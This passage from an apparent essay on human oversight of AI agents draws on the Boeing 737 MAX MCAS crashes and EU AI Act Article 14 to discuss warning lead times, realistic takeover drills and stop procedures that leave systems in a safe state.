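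The person then needs time to notice the warning, understand the problem and act. Suppose a server's disk is filling by two percentage points a minute, and the person needs one minute to notice, five to understand and two to act. The agent has to warn them by the time the disk is 84% full, eight minutes before it runs out of space. If it waits until 92%, they have only four minutes. A clear handover note that cut the time to understand from five minutes to one would make the later warning just early enough. Designers can therefore gain time by improving the information as well as by sending it sooner.

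These times have to come from realistic tests. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser in a simulator to test how pilots responded to an unwanted MCAS command. They did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause such a command, so the pilots did not face the other alarms it would set off. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately. The crews on the three real flights each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB adds that pilots have few opportunities to practise emergencies, and that competing alerts can narrow their attention and delay their response. Overseers who seldom take over from an AI agent would probably benefit from drills in which the agent fails partway through a task and misleading messages appear.

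### What the law requires

US aviation rules already required the kind of controls and alerts that the 737 MAX pilots needed. One rule requires that pilots be able to initially counter a failure in automatic flight controls, without exceptional skill or strength, by switching the system off or overriding it with the normal controls. Another requires alerts to be easy to understand even when several appear at once.

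Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS command as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly. Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions were wrong, even though they followed industry guidelines, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). They also found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods of testing assumptions about pilots and make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure.

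Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. The procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, not just end the program. In the shop example, a button that left four servers unable to read the database would not meet this requirement. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and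 credit scoring.

Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to take over, or how to test whether they can. A developer could fill that gap by running trials in which ordinary users have to stop the system partway through a task, while facing every alarm a real fault would set off, and then repair what the system left behind. The NTSB wanted this kind of evidence from aircraft manufacturers.
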